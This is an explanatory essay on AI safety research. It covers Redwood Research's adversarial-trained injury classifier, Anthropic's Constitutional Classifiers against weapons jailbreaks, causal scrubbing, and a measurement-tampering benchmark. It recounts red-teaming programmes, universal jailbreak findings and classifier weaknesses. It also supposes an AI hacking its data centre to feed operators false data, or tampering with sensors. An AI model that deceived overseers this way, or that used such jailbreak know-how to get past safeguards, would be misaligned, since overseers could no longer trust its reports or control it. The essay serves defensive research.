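Ziegler's most far-reaching criticism was of the task itself. A classifier that doesn't understand that a scene involves an injury will let the scene through, however well its training has directed it towards preventing injuries. Ziegler called this a capability failure rather than a failure of intent alignment, where a system understands what people want but does something else. A much bigger classifier would probably have done better, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from it.

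In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues also attributed many of the failures to the limits of their 304-million-parameter model and expected a larger one to do substantially better. But they doubted that size alone would solve the problem, because the best models of the time still failed to understand many things that people understand.

Thomas's passage doesn't fit the explanation very well, because it describes a death explicitly and takes no special knowledge to understand. In a comment on the postmortem, Quintin Pope reported giving the passage to GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 got it wrong when he simply asked whether it contained violence or injury, but picked out the death when he asked it to go through the text step by step. GPT-3 evidently had the knowledge it needed but didn't always use it, and the smaller classifier may have had a similar problem.

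Thomas replied that he had designed the passage to fool Redwood's classifier, so it was unsurprising that a different model got it right. He said what matters is how easily someone can find a failure by attacking the new model directly. Pope agreed that this would be worth testing, but pointed out that GPT-3 had also failed until he asked it to reason. He also noted that a model that answers yes or no has no score on which to set a strict threshold, so he suggested asking it several times and blocking the text if enough of the answers were yes.

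### Catastrophes that only a capable system can cause

Ziegler's remedy was to choose tasks in which only a capable system could cause a catastrophe. His example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds its operators false data so that everything looks fine. A system that doesn't understand computers can't do this by accident, and Ziegler thought one that understands them well enough should find it easy to avoid, since it would just have to refrain from a complicated plan. He considered this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment.

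He suggested two changes to make the injury project more like this. Redwood could count only vividly described injuries in completions, and it could train the story generator itself to avoid injuries instead of putting a classifier after it. A generator too weak to write a convincing stabbing would then almost never fail. A generator that did write one must have learned something about how people describe injuries, and could in principle use that to avoid writing them.

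In May, Redwood considered training the generator with reinforcement learning but decided that the main benefit would be efficiency, because the system would discard fewer drafts. In September, however, Ziegler wanted to train the generator because its failures would be more informative about alignment.

The remedy would make failures more informative, but not necessarily rarer. A system can know how to avoid a catastrophe and still fail to do so in a rare situation its training didn't cover, which is the problem Redwood set out to solve. Ziegler's argument depends on the system having "the right incentives". When a commenter asked what those were, nobody answered in the thread. Ziegler wrote that it would be interesting to see whether things worked out so nicely in practice.

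### What happened to the follow-up project

Redwood didn't rebuild the injury classifier. Rubi Hudson asked why the team was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. Ziegler replied that the team could learn faster on simpler problems, and that the changes he had described would basically mean starting from scratch. The new, simpler tasks still had a definite kind of catastrophe, and attackers could still use any input they liked. But a program could check the results, so the team no longer had to wait for contractors to label them.

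Redwood planned to use these tasks to test several of Ziegler's explanations, including those about how often to retrain and whether to train on the worst failures. It also planned to look for automatic ways to attack language models and to try simple forms of relaxed adversarial training, which, unlike ordinary adversarial training, doesn't require an actual input that makes the model fail.

The follow-up ended without the progress Redwood wanted. A Berkeley professor who advised the team wrote in 2023 that the team had tried a number of simpler settings and stopped after several months. He thought it should have taken only one or two months to decide to stop. Part of the delay came from unfamiliarity with earlier research, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. He had the impression that Redwood then started taking related literature more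 seriously.

Redwood also did some theoretical work on relaxed adversarial training. Greenblatt, who took part, told Shlegeris that it "didn't go anywhere". He said the work involved no machine-learning models for a while, which he still considered fairly reasonable.

The team's explanations remain mostly untested because the original project had too many possible causes of failure for anyone to tell which ones mattered, and the project meant to separate them stopped early.

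### Should Redwood have expected to fail?

In a 2023 assessment of Redwood, a group of outside critics called the failure entirely unsurprising. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, with little success. The critics cited RobustBench, a public ranking of defences for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, even the best defence got fewer than half the images right when an attacker could make barely perceptible changes to them.

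Redwood had also chosen a harder version of the problem, because its attackers could write anything. Researchers call such inputs unrestricted adversarial examples. The critics saw almost no progress in defending image classifiers against them. They conceded that some features of text might make defence easier, but thought the many successful attacks on language models showed that those features wouldn't be enough. They believed a more thorough literature review and conversations with experts could have saved considerable time and money.

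The professor who had advised Redwood replied that people can always make the failure of an ambitious project look obvious afterwards. He agreed that most machine-learning researchers would have told Redwood the project wasn't feasible, but said people had also advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but taken too long to notice that its approach wasn't working. The critics accepted that the problem was a reasonable choice, but still thought the team should have brought some new idea to it because so many others had failed to solve it.

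The adviser criticized Redwood for taking on two ambitious goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. He said Redwood cared mainly about the attacks and had added the human definition somewhat arbitrarily, though Ziegler had told Filan that the choice was deliberate. The adviser also noted that the conference reviewers seemed to like the human definition best. It made every experiment slower, and Redwood dropped it in its next project.

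Other commenters thought Redwood's project more closely resembled Dynabench and Adversarial NLI than what the critics had compared it to. In those projects, researchers ask people to write text that fools a language model, then use the text to test or train models. One commenter estimated that perhaps a hundred earlier papers had used this approach, but still considered it underexplored and was glad Redwood had investigated it.

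Ziegler and colleagues discuss both of these projects in their paper, along with an earlier effort to harden a classifier for offensive speech in a similar way. In most of this earlier work, people could easily find mistakes without help. Redwood chose an easier task and aimed for higher reliability. After some adversarial training, its contractors began to struggle to find mistakes, so the team built the editing tool. The paper also cites a 2018 proposal on unrestricted adversarial examples. The team therefore knew about the relevant research by the time it published, though the citations don't show whether it had read that research before starting.

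A member of Redwood's team defended the result by comparing Redwood's classifier with Dynabench's sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. He had fooled Dynabench's classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needed Redwood's tools to fool Redwood's. This was one person's informal trial on two different tasks. It is also weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because contractors without tools took an average of 20 minutes to fool even Redwood's baseline classifier. Some of the advantage over Dynabench probably came from Redwood's easier task and very strict threshold.

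Earlier research supported the prediction that attackers would still be able to beat the classifier, and they did. But that research was a poor guide to how often the classifier would fail on ordinary stories. An ImageNet classifier has to pick the right label from 1,000 categories, while Redwood's classifier could reject a quarter of harmless snippets with no measurable loss of quality. This made failures on ordinary stories extremely rare even before adversarial training.

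It also created a problem, because it is hard to show that anything else helps when a strict threshold already stops nearly all injuries. A commenter on the May post suggested picking a task where wrongly blocking harmless text matters as much as missing harmful text, so that researchers can't solve it with a strict threshold. A team member agreed that this might have been wise, although the classifiers hardly differed at looser thresholds either. Redwood could have learned most of this from the baseline and a modest set of labelled stories, before collecting thousands of attacks.

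### Shlegeris's retrospective

In the podcast, published more than three years after the postmortem, Shlegeris said that the classifier project had gone "surprisingly badly" and had had little impact (Redwood Research, 2026). At first it occupied everyone at Redwood, perhaps six people, and the number grew over the first six months before falling to four. In late 2021 the leadership decided that the project had gone pretty well and split Redwood between more adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that judgement was perhaps a little premature.

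He wished that Redwood had set a lower bar for success and published something sooner. The team, he thought, should have assumed that its first machine-learning paper of this kind would be bad and chosen a project short enough for that not to matter. He suggested a one-month project with a tangible result, so that the team could go through the whole process once and learn from it. He also thought Redwood should have favoured small projects in general, because so few people were working on AI safety at the time that many easy and useful experiments had not been done.

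Redwood's experience somewhat supports this advice. The criticism that led to the postmortem came only after publication, as did the discovery that the classifier had barely learned from the rewrites. A rough paper on the baseline classifier might have drawn the same questions much earlier, when the team could still have changed the task. The adviser wished the follow-up had stopped after a month or two, which suggests that Redwood hadn't yet learned to stop quickly.

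Shlegeris blamed the overstated claims on pressure to make Redwood look strong and competent. Anthropic was new and competing with Redwood for some of the same hires, and Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for safety researchers to work. He felt that Anthropic was pitching itself dishonestly and that he had to compete on those terms, which he now calls a foolish mistake. He thinks Redwood should have relied on high standards of accuracy to attract people who cared about them. This is his own recollection of a rivalry, and he said he hadn't been hugely involved in presenting the paper and didn't remember all the details.

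Greenblatt was less sure that smaller projects were the answer. He wondered whether Redwood had overcorrected and was now doing too little research that would have an obvious and very large effect if it succeeded. A month-long project limits the loss if it fails, but few people would expect one to produce a system that almost never fails.

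## Why was a similar classifier adopted three years later?

In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris said he had asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped Perez's team build a similar classifier. By his account, Perez said that it had not, or not very much. This is the most direct evidence that Redwood's method went unused, but it is second-hand and comes from a transcript that an AI system edited and Redwood spot-checked.

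Perez's team built its classifier to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to get help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Neither cites Redwood's paper, although both cite later research by Redwood staff, and Sharma and colleagues thank Shlegeris and Greenblatt for feedback.

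At least some of the team knew about Redwood's injury classifier. Perez and two Anthropic colleagues co-wrote *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, December 2024), which describes an attempt to stop language models from helping anyone build a bomb. The paper calls this work quite similar to Redwood's because both projects aimed for a system that never fails and neither succeeded. Sharma and colleagues cite the paper, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they didn't build on Redwood's project.

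### From written rules to a working filter

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without scientific training would need detailed help with many steps, and that the help would have to be reliable because a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

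The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list permitted topics as well, so that the classifier doesn't block too many harmless questions.

The team then generates training data using a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes questions in every category and answers them. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and has it write new ones, which is called automated red teaming. Harmless text from outside contractors helps reduce false alarms.

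When the team notices a gap, it can edit the rules and generate new examples, whereas Redwood had to wait each time for contractors to write and label them.

The finished system has two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier scores the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time while the model is producing it, so the user can start reading immediately. As soon as the score passes a threshold, the classifier cuts the answer off.

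Redwood's filter scored finished sentences and could throw one away and draw another. Anthropic's filter can't take back words that the user has already read, so the highest score so far is what counts. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If *z_t* is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, and σ converts a raw score into a probability, the prediction they train at that token is:

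*p_t* = (1 − ω) · σ(*z_t*) + ω · max σ(*z_τ*), where the maximum runs over the tokens up to *t*

Training compares *p_t* with a label for the whole answer, harmful or harmless. The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token's own score counts. It rises steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training, when only the highest score counts. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because training then corrects only the highest-scoring token.

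### Two systems and two sets of results

Sharma and colleagues report impressive results against human attackers for an early prototype. They report few drawbacks for ordinary users for a later version, whose defenses they tested only with automated attacks.

The prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to protect the same model. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. A language model graded each answer against what a model without safeguards would give, and an answer counted if it earned at least half that model's score.

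None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the grader required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on the attackers' own accounts of their time.

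One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but the team traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output. It is fair not to count this against the classifier, but a real attacker would still have got the answers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have released it in that form. The result showed that a very strict filter could stop universal jailbreaks for the length of the programme, but not that a usable filter could do the same.

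For the later version, the team fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on rules about chemical weapons alone. It then ran 5,681 automated attacks using techniques that were not in the training data. The protected model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model with only its refusal training. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

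The chemical-weapons rules were also narrower than those in the human test. When the team applied its improved method to the broader set, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Why Anthropic could accept some failures

Redwood treated a single injury as a catastrophe, whereas Sharma and colleagues assumed that making a weapon takes many steps, so a few leaked answers would do limited harm. They illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure based on their most successful participant, and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the attacker's chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

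This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would break that assumption, because a strategy that works on one question would probably work on the next. An attacker who can retry failed questions would also do better than 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not an estimate, but it explains how they could call the project a success even though attackers extracted some harmful information.

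### The commitment behind the project

Sharma and colleagues did the work under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers with such policies generally test whether a model could, for instance, substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it could, the developer must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead.

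A policy like this creates demand for safety research inside the company. It also sets a deadline, because the safeguard has to work by the time a model crosses the threshold. The Forum notes that some developers forecast risks to plan when their safeguards must be ready. Sharma and colleagues expected their classifiers to play a crucial role for models that need "ASL-3 deployment standards", a stricter tier of protection in Anthropic's policy.

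In Shlegeris's terms, the policy increased the pressure on Anthropic to use a technique like this one, but the company still had to make it convenient enough. Sharma and colleagues had described their later version as practical to deploy. A year later, however, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, wrote that its refusals and the computing power it required had limited its use.

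### A cheaper and stronger successor

Cunningham and colleagues began by attacking the original design again, with thresholds that allowed few false alarms. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took the attackers an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates. The original design was therefore vulnerable to universal jailbreaks after all, at least with thresholds that a product could use.

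The team first had the classifier judge each answer together with the question that prompted it, because text that looks innocent alone can be harmful in context. This "exchange classifier" resisted attacks better but took 50% more computing to run. Next, the team put a smaller classifier in front to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

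The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which takes much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

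Each conversation used to train the probe has one label, but the probe must score it word by word, and a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to flag those harmless openings. The team instead gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, and averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system calls a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination caught more attacks than either did alone in the team's tests, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier.

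| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

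The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the original design still added around 23.7%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found so few weaknesses. At the original design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But in the two-stage system, where participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak, outside experts found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

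Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt copy of the original system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system usually runs on real requests without affecting what users see, so this test alone wouldn't count as adoption. But Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they measured the refusal rates in their comparison during the first week after deployment. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is specific. Cunningham and colleagues also write that in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier picks out content on sensitive topics such as biology, and a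 second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

### The two projects side by side

| | Redwood's injury classifier | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm targeted | Any new injury to a person or animal in a story | Detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Classifier model | DeBERTa V3 Large, 304 million parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prototype, Claude 3.5 Haiku later; sizes unpublished |
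| Source of training data | Stories and attacks labelled by contractors, with some paraphrases by GPT-3 | Mostly text written by language models from a list of rules |
| Rounds | Three rounds of collecting attacks | Repeated updates as the team found weaknesses, then three redesigns by 2026 |
| Measure of success | Almost no injuries, even under attack | No single strategy that works on nearly every question, with few extra refusals |
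| Cost | At least two drafts for each sentence delivered | 23.7% more computing in 2025, far less by 2026 |
| Who needed it, and when | No developer was waiting for it | Anthropic, before its models crossed a danger threshold |

The two projects' attack times are not comparable. At Redwood, an attacker with the editing tool needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier, while the only high-risk weakness in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours to find. But Redwood's attackers wrote the harmful sentence themselves and needed to fool only one classifier, whose score they could watch as they typed. Anthropic's attackers had to get past both a model's refusal training and the classifiers to make the model write something useful.

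The attacks could also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

### Would better language models have been enough?

Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, which surely helped. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Better models could also generate the training data. Redwood had failed to get varied attacks from a language model, but by 2025 a model could produce varied questions, answers and attacks from a description.

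The training data also mattered, independently of the better model. Sharma and colleagues tried giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions to act as the classifier, without special training. Although Sonnet is the larger model, it stopped fewer attacks and refused more harmless requests than the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers, and it cost more to run.

The bomb project supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had much better models than Redwood did, and they chose a far narrower target because they expected it to be easier. Every defence they tried still failed against some attack. One classifier based on GPT-4o, then among the best models available, withstood three kinds of attack but failed completely against a fourth. The team's own classifier, also based on GPT-4o, let through one of 321 known jailbreaks, which they counted as a failure because they had no threshold to tighten.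 They suggested that fine-tuning might fix the problem, and Sharma and colleagues did fine-tune their classifiers.

Constitutional Classifiers would have failed this test too, because up to 5% of automated attacks got past the 2025 version. The bomb project's attackers also had more help than most real attackers, including access to the classifier's instructions. So much of the difference between Anthropic's success and the two earlier failures comes from how each team defined success.

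Neither Redwood nor Anthropic ran experiments to measure how much the model and the data each contributed. Someone could train Redwood's small classifier on Anthropic's synthetic data, or train a 2025 model on Redwood's injury data. Even then, the two causes would be hard to separate completely, because writing good synthetic data requires a good language model.

### Which parts of Redwood's approach carried over?

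Anthropic's system resembles Redwood's baseline, a separate classifier with a carefully chosen threshold, more than the adversarial training that Redwood set out to test. Redwood had found that its baseline did as well on ordinary stories as the classifiers trained on attacks. Sharma and colleagues also had disappointing results in early experiments when they trained the main model on successful attacks. What the model learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from prose to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers. They still used adversarial training, since their data includes attacks, but language models wrote most of these.

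Redwood's editing tool had no obvious place in that process. On his podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic never needed anything so elaborate because its simpler methods were already working well. Shlegeris thought such a tool might have made Anthropic's contractors 10% or 20% faster, and that busy teams often skip improvements of that size. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic was probably limited more by its own staff's time. Both were guessing about another organisation's project, but the papers fit Greenblatt's explanation, because faster contractors matter less when a model writes the data.

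Redwood also hadn't had to solve the problem that held back Anthropic's prototype, which was refusing too many harmless requests. Redwood's filter rejected a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can replace a rejected sentence, but a chat service that refused a quarter of harmless requests would lose its users. These mistaken refusals are easier to avoid when the harm is narrower. Few conversations with Claude come anywhere near weapons, while 2.4% of Redwood's random story snippets contained an injury. Mistaken refusals are still hard to avoid where harmful and harmless topics meet, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions.

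### Would Redwood's classifier have found a user with a different task?

Shlegeris thinks the main difference between the projects was that Redwood used "kind of a dumb and fake definition of failure" instead of a real one. Redwood also wasn't thinking of language models as systems that answer questions, because it started in mid-2021, before ChatGPT. Greenblatt thinks Redwood should perhaps have built something like Constitutional Classifiers in 2022 or 2023, and that this might have been a huge win.

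If Redwood had studied a realistic harm, its results would have been easier for a developer to use, but Redwood would still have been an outside group without a product. Anthropic's researchers could measure refusals on real conversations and work with the engineers who ran the service. About half of the 2026 paper's 29 authors worked on infrastructure or monitoring. The team also found that software bugs could make a good classifier ineffective, as one did in the 2025 test, so it recommends testing the whole system.

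The commitment's effect is harder to assess. It explains why Anthropic concentrated on weapons and kept improving the system after the first version proved expensive. But the company might have built a filter anyway once millions of people could query its models, and OpenAI built one under its own policy. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots popular and Redwood had finished its classifier, so comparing the two projects can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of having a product to protect.

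## Why did two research groups give up interpretability tools they had built?

Redwood Research put much of its effort into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its individual parts calculate. In 2022 its researchers built a way to score such explanations. The scores were low, and Redwood left the field a few months later. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up another tool, the sparse autoencoder, after a much simpler method beat it at a practical task.

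### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

A neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate calculations, whose results are lists of numbers called activations. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which calculations matter for some behaviour and what each one represents. Researchers usually tested such explanations by disabling part of the model and checking whether the model's performance got worse, but every team chose its own tests. Lawrence Chan and his colleagues proposed a standard procedure in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

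The researchers write their explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the model. A program then swaps in activations from other inputs, making every swap that should not matter if the explanation is right.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the answers, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. When the model processes (5, 6, 7), the program can replace A's activation with the one A produced for (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. It can't use A's activation from an input that starts with 2. Since the explanation treats C as irrelevant, the program can replace C's activation with one from any input.

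The program works backwards from the output, makes all these swaps together, and repeats this for many inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before, but if C carries something the model needs, performance will drop.

Many earlier tests set the activations of one part of a model to zero or to their average. Chan and his colleagues objected that the part might never produce those values in normal use, so the model could get worse, or even better, for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. An activation from another real input has normal values but carries no information about the current input.

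### What a score of 72% means

The score compares the model's loss before and after the swaps. Loss is a penalty that is small when a model gives the right answer a high probability, and large when the model is confident in a wrong answer. The formula is:

loss recovered = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_model)

*L*_model is the model's normal loss, *L*_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and *L*_shuffled is its loss after the researchers shuffle its answers so that each goes with a random input. An explanation scores 100% if the swaps don't raise the loss, and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling the answers does.

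One of Redwood's tests used a tiny model that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, meaning every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The model was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its answers raised the loss to 4.30. After the swaps that Redwood's most detailed explanation allowed, the loss was 1.22. That explanation therefore scored (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 72%.

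This percentage does not show that Redwood had explained almost three quarters of what the model does. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that it is not very meaningful as a fraction. It can even be negative or exceed 100%. Shuffled answers are an extremely easy baseline to beat, because the model is confident about nearly every string and shuffling makes many of those confident answers wrong. About 26% of the test strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573 and score 87%.

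Redwood's most detailed explanation of its tiny model therefore did worse than a constant guess by this measure. The team itself pointed this out in a comment and conceded that the original post should probably have included the comparison. Someone replied that the team shouldn't expect anyone else to care about results worse than a constant guess without a very good justification.

The team still thought the explanation had captured something, and one intermediate test supports this. In that test, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant guess, but it classified 87% of the strings correctly. Always answering "unbalanced" would have been right only 74% of the time. The scrubbed model had therefore kept some information about the strings. Its loss was high because it was overconfident when wrong, which the loss penalizes heavily.

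### The published scores

Redwood's explanation of the parentheses model involves three attention heads, components that gather information from different positions in the input. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The researchers first tested this outline, then added claims about how the heads make these checks.

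They also tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a document and "Harry" comes up again, a model tends to predict "Potter". Researchers had attributed this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and use what came after it. Redwood studied these heads in a small two-layer language model.

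| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Parentheses: what the three heads check | 93% |
| Parentheses: with details of how two heads count | 88% |
| Parentheses: with details of how the third head tracks nesting | 84% |
| Parentheses: with both sets of details | 72% |
| Repeated text: simple explanation | 35% |
| Repeated text: refined explanation | 86% |

The simple explanation of induction heads scored poorly. Redwood improved it by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by including more routes for information to reach them. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, reports a score of 89% for a refined but messier explanation, and describes the result as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

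With the parentheses model, the score fell as the explanation became more detailed. This is expected because each additional claim allows more swaps, and any small error in the claims lowers the score further. The most detailed test combined activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run.

The method can also be too lenient. When the researchers left out the claim about the opening parenthesis, their explanation still scored 88%, and they couldn't tell from the score that something was missing. Strings with equal numbers of each kind often start with an opening parenthesis, so a head that checks both conditions behaves much like a head that checks one. An explanation can also score too well if it ignores a part that normally suppresses the behaviour. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to an explanation wherever that would change the score most, so that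 researchers couldn't leave out anything important.

### Why Redwood left interpretability

When Chan and his colleagues published the method, they expected it to be a big part of Redwood's future interpretability work. Instead, it became one of the reasons Redwood did little more interpretability work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that Redwood had scored various explanations researchers had proposed over the years, and that the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris said this "kind of shook us a little", because they had believed some of those explanations were good.

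One of them was Redwood's own published account of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, works out which of two people a sentence should mention next. Variengien, who had worked on that account, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He scrubbed the attention heads outside the proposed circuit and left unchanged all the layers that the original research hadn't studied. Shlegeris described Redwood's results on this task as mediocre.

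Greenblatt had meanwhile reached a similar view through an unpublished project. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers compute whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He picked this because it matters a lot to a model's predictions, whereas he thought most researchers picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. He read an enormous amount of web text and found many small rules, corrections to those rules, and corrections to the corrections. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions other than to train another machine-learning model.

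His experience also suggests how an explanation can pass earlier tests and then score poorly. A researcher changes one part of a model, sees the expected effect and concludes that this part is how the model does the task. But the part may be only one of many mechanisms, perhaps a minor one. Greenblatt complained that researchers often don't ask how much of the effect their mechanism explains. With causal scrubbing, they have to, because it removes everything the explanation leaves out.

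By December 2022 Shlegeris had serious doubts about interpretability research as a whole. Redwood was running a training programme in the subject, and outside critics later reported that it had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for it. Shlegeris lectured in the programme, and during a week-long break he asked himself whether the work made sense. He and Greenblatt also tried to list problems that nobody could solve without understanding a model's internals. For most of the problems they listed, they could think of an easier first project that didn't involve detailed explanations.

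The scores were only part of the reason, and would have been a weak reason by themselves. They came mostly from small models, on a scale whose zero point is hard to interpret, and even a partial explanation may be useful. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is a 2023 dialogue between Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team. It opens with the argument that current work explains so little of models' performance that it is probably far from useful. One reader replied that most researchers in the field weren't counting on explaining nearly everything. Whether Redwood was right to leave depends more on whether partial explanations are useful than on any particular percentage.

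Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have stayed out of interpretability and spent the time working out what an overall plan for AI safety would need. He also told Greenblatt that, once they had gone into it, they should have worked more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at things and reporting what they saw. Redwood instead spent much of its time developing methods and tested each only a little.

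### Who used causal scrubbing?

In a later review of the method, posted under the original article, Shlegeris called its negative results its main contribution. Redwood stopped because of them, but as far as he could tell they had little influence on anyone else. He suggested that other researchers didn't take up the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad, though in his opinion the explanations really are unimpressive. He also thought that researchers in the field cared little about checking whether explanations are faithful, and that Redwood had failed to persuade people that a poor score matters.

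The second reason is unusual because it gave researchers an incentive to avoid the method even if it worked perfectly, whereas most unadopted safety methods cost too much or don't work well enough. A team that had just explained some behaviour could publish without running the test, and running it would probably weaken the paper. Journals or conferences could change this by requiring a score, but Redwood had no power to do so.

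A reply to the review listed several uses. The person who wrote the reply had checked an existing explanation of how a small model does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. All of this research was on toy models, not on AI systems that people use.

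Shlegeris ended up recommending a different test, in which researchers who work with a model's internals pick a practical task and measure whether their technique does it better than the alternatives.

### Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for such tasks. One candidate was backdoor detection. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and Redwood wanted to catch this while the model was running. The team first tried sophisticated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt said the team had been slow to find this out.

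Another Redwood project produced a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, for detecting measurement tampering. Suppose an AI system guards a warehouse, and its owner relies on three sensors to tell whether the goods are still there. The system could make all three readings look fine either by protecting the goods or by tampering with the sensors. Redwood built text datasets with this structure. When every measurement looks good, a detection method has to determine whether the outcome was actually good. It isn't given the answers for those cases in training, because nobody would have them in the situation Redwood was worried about.

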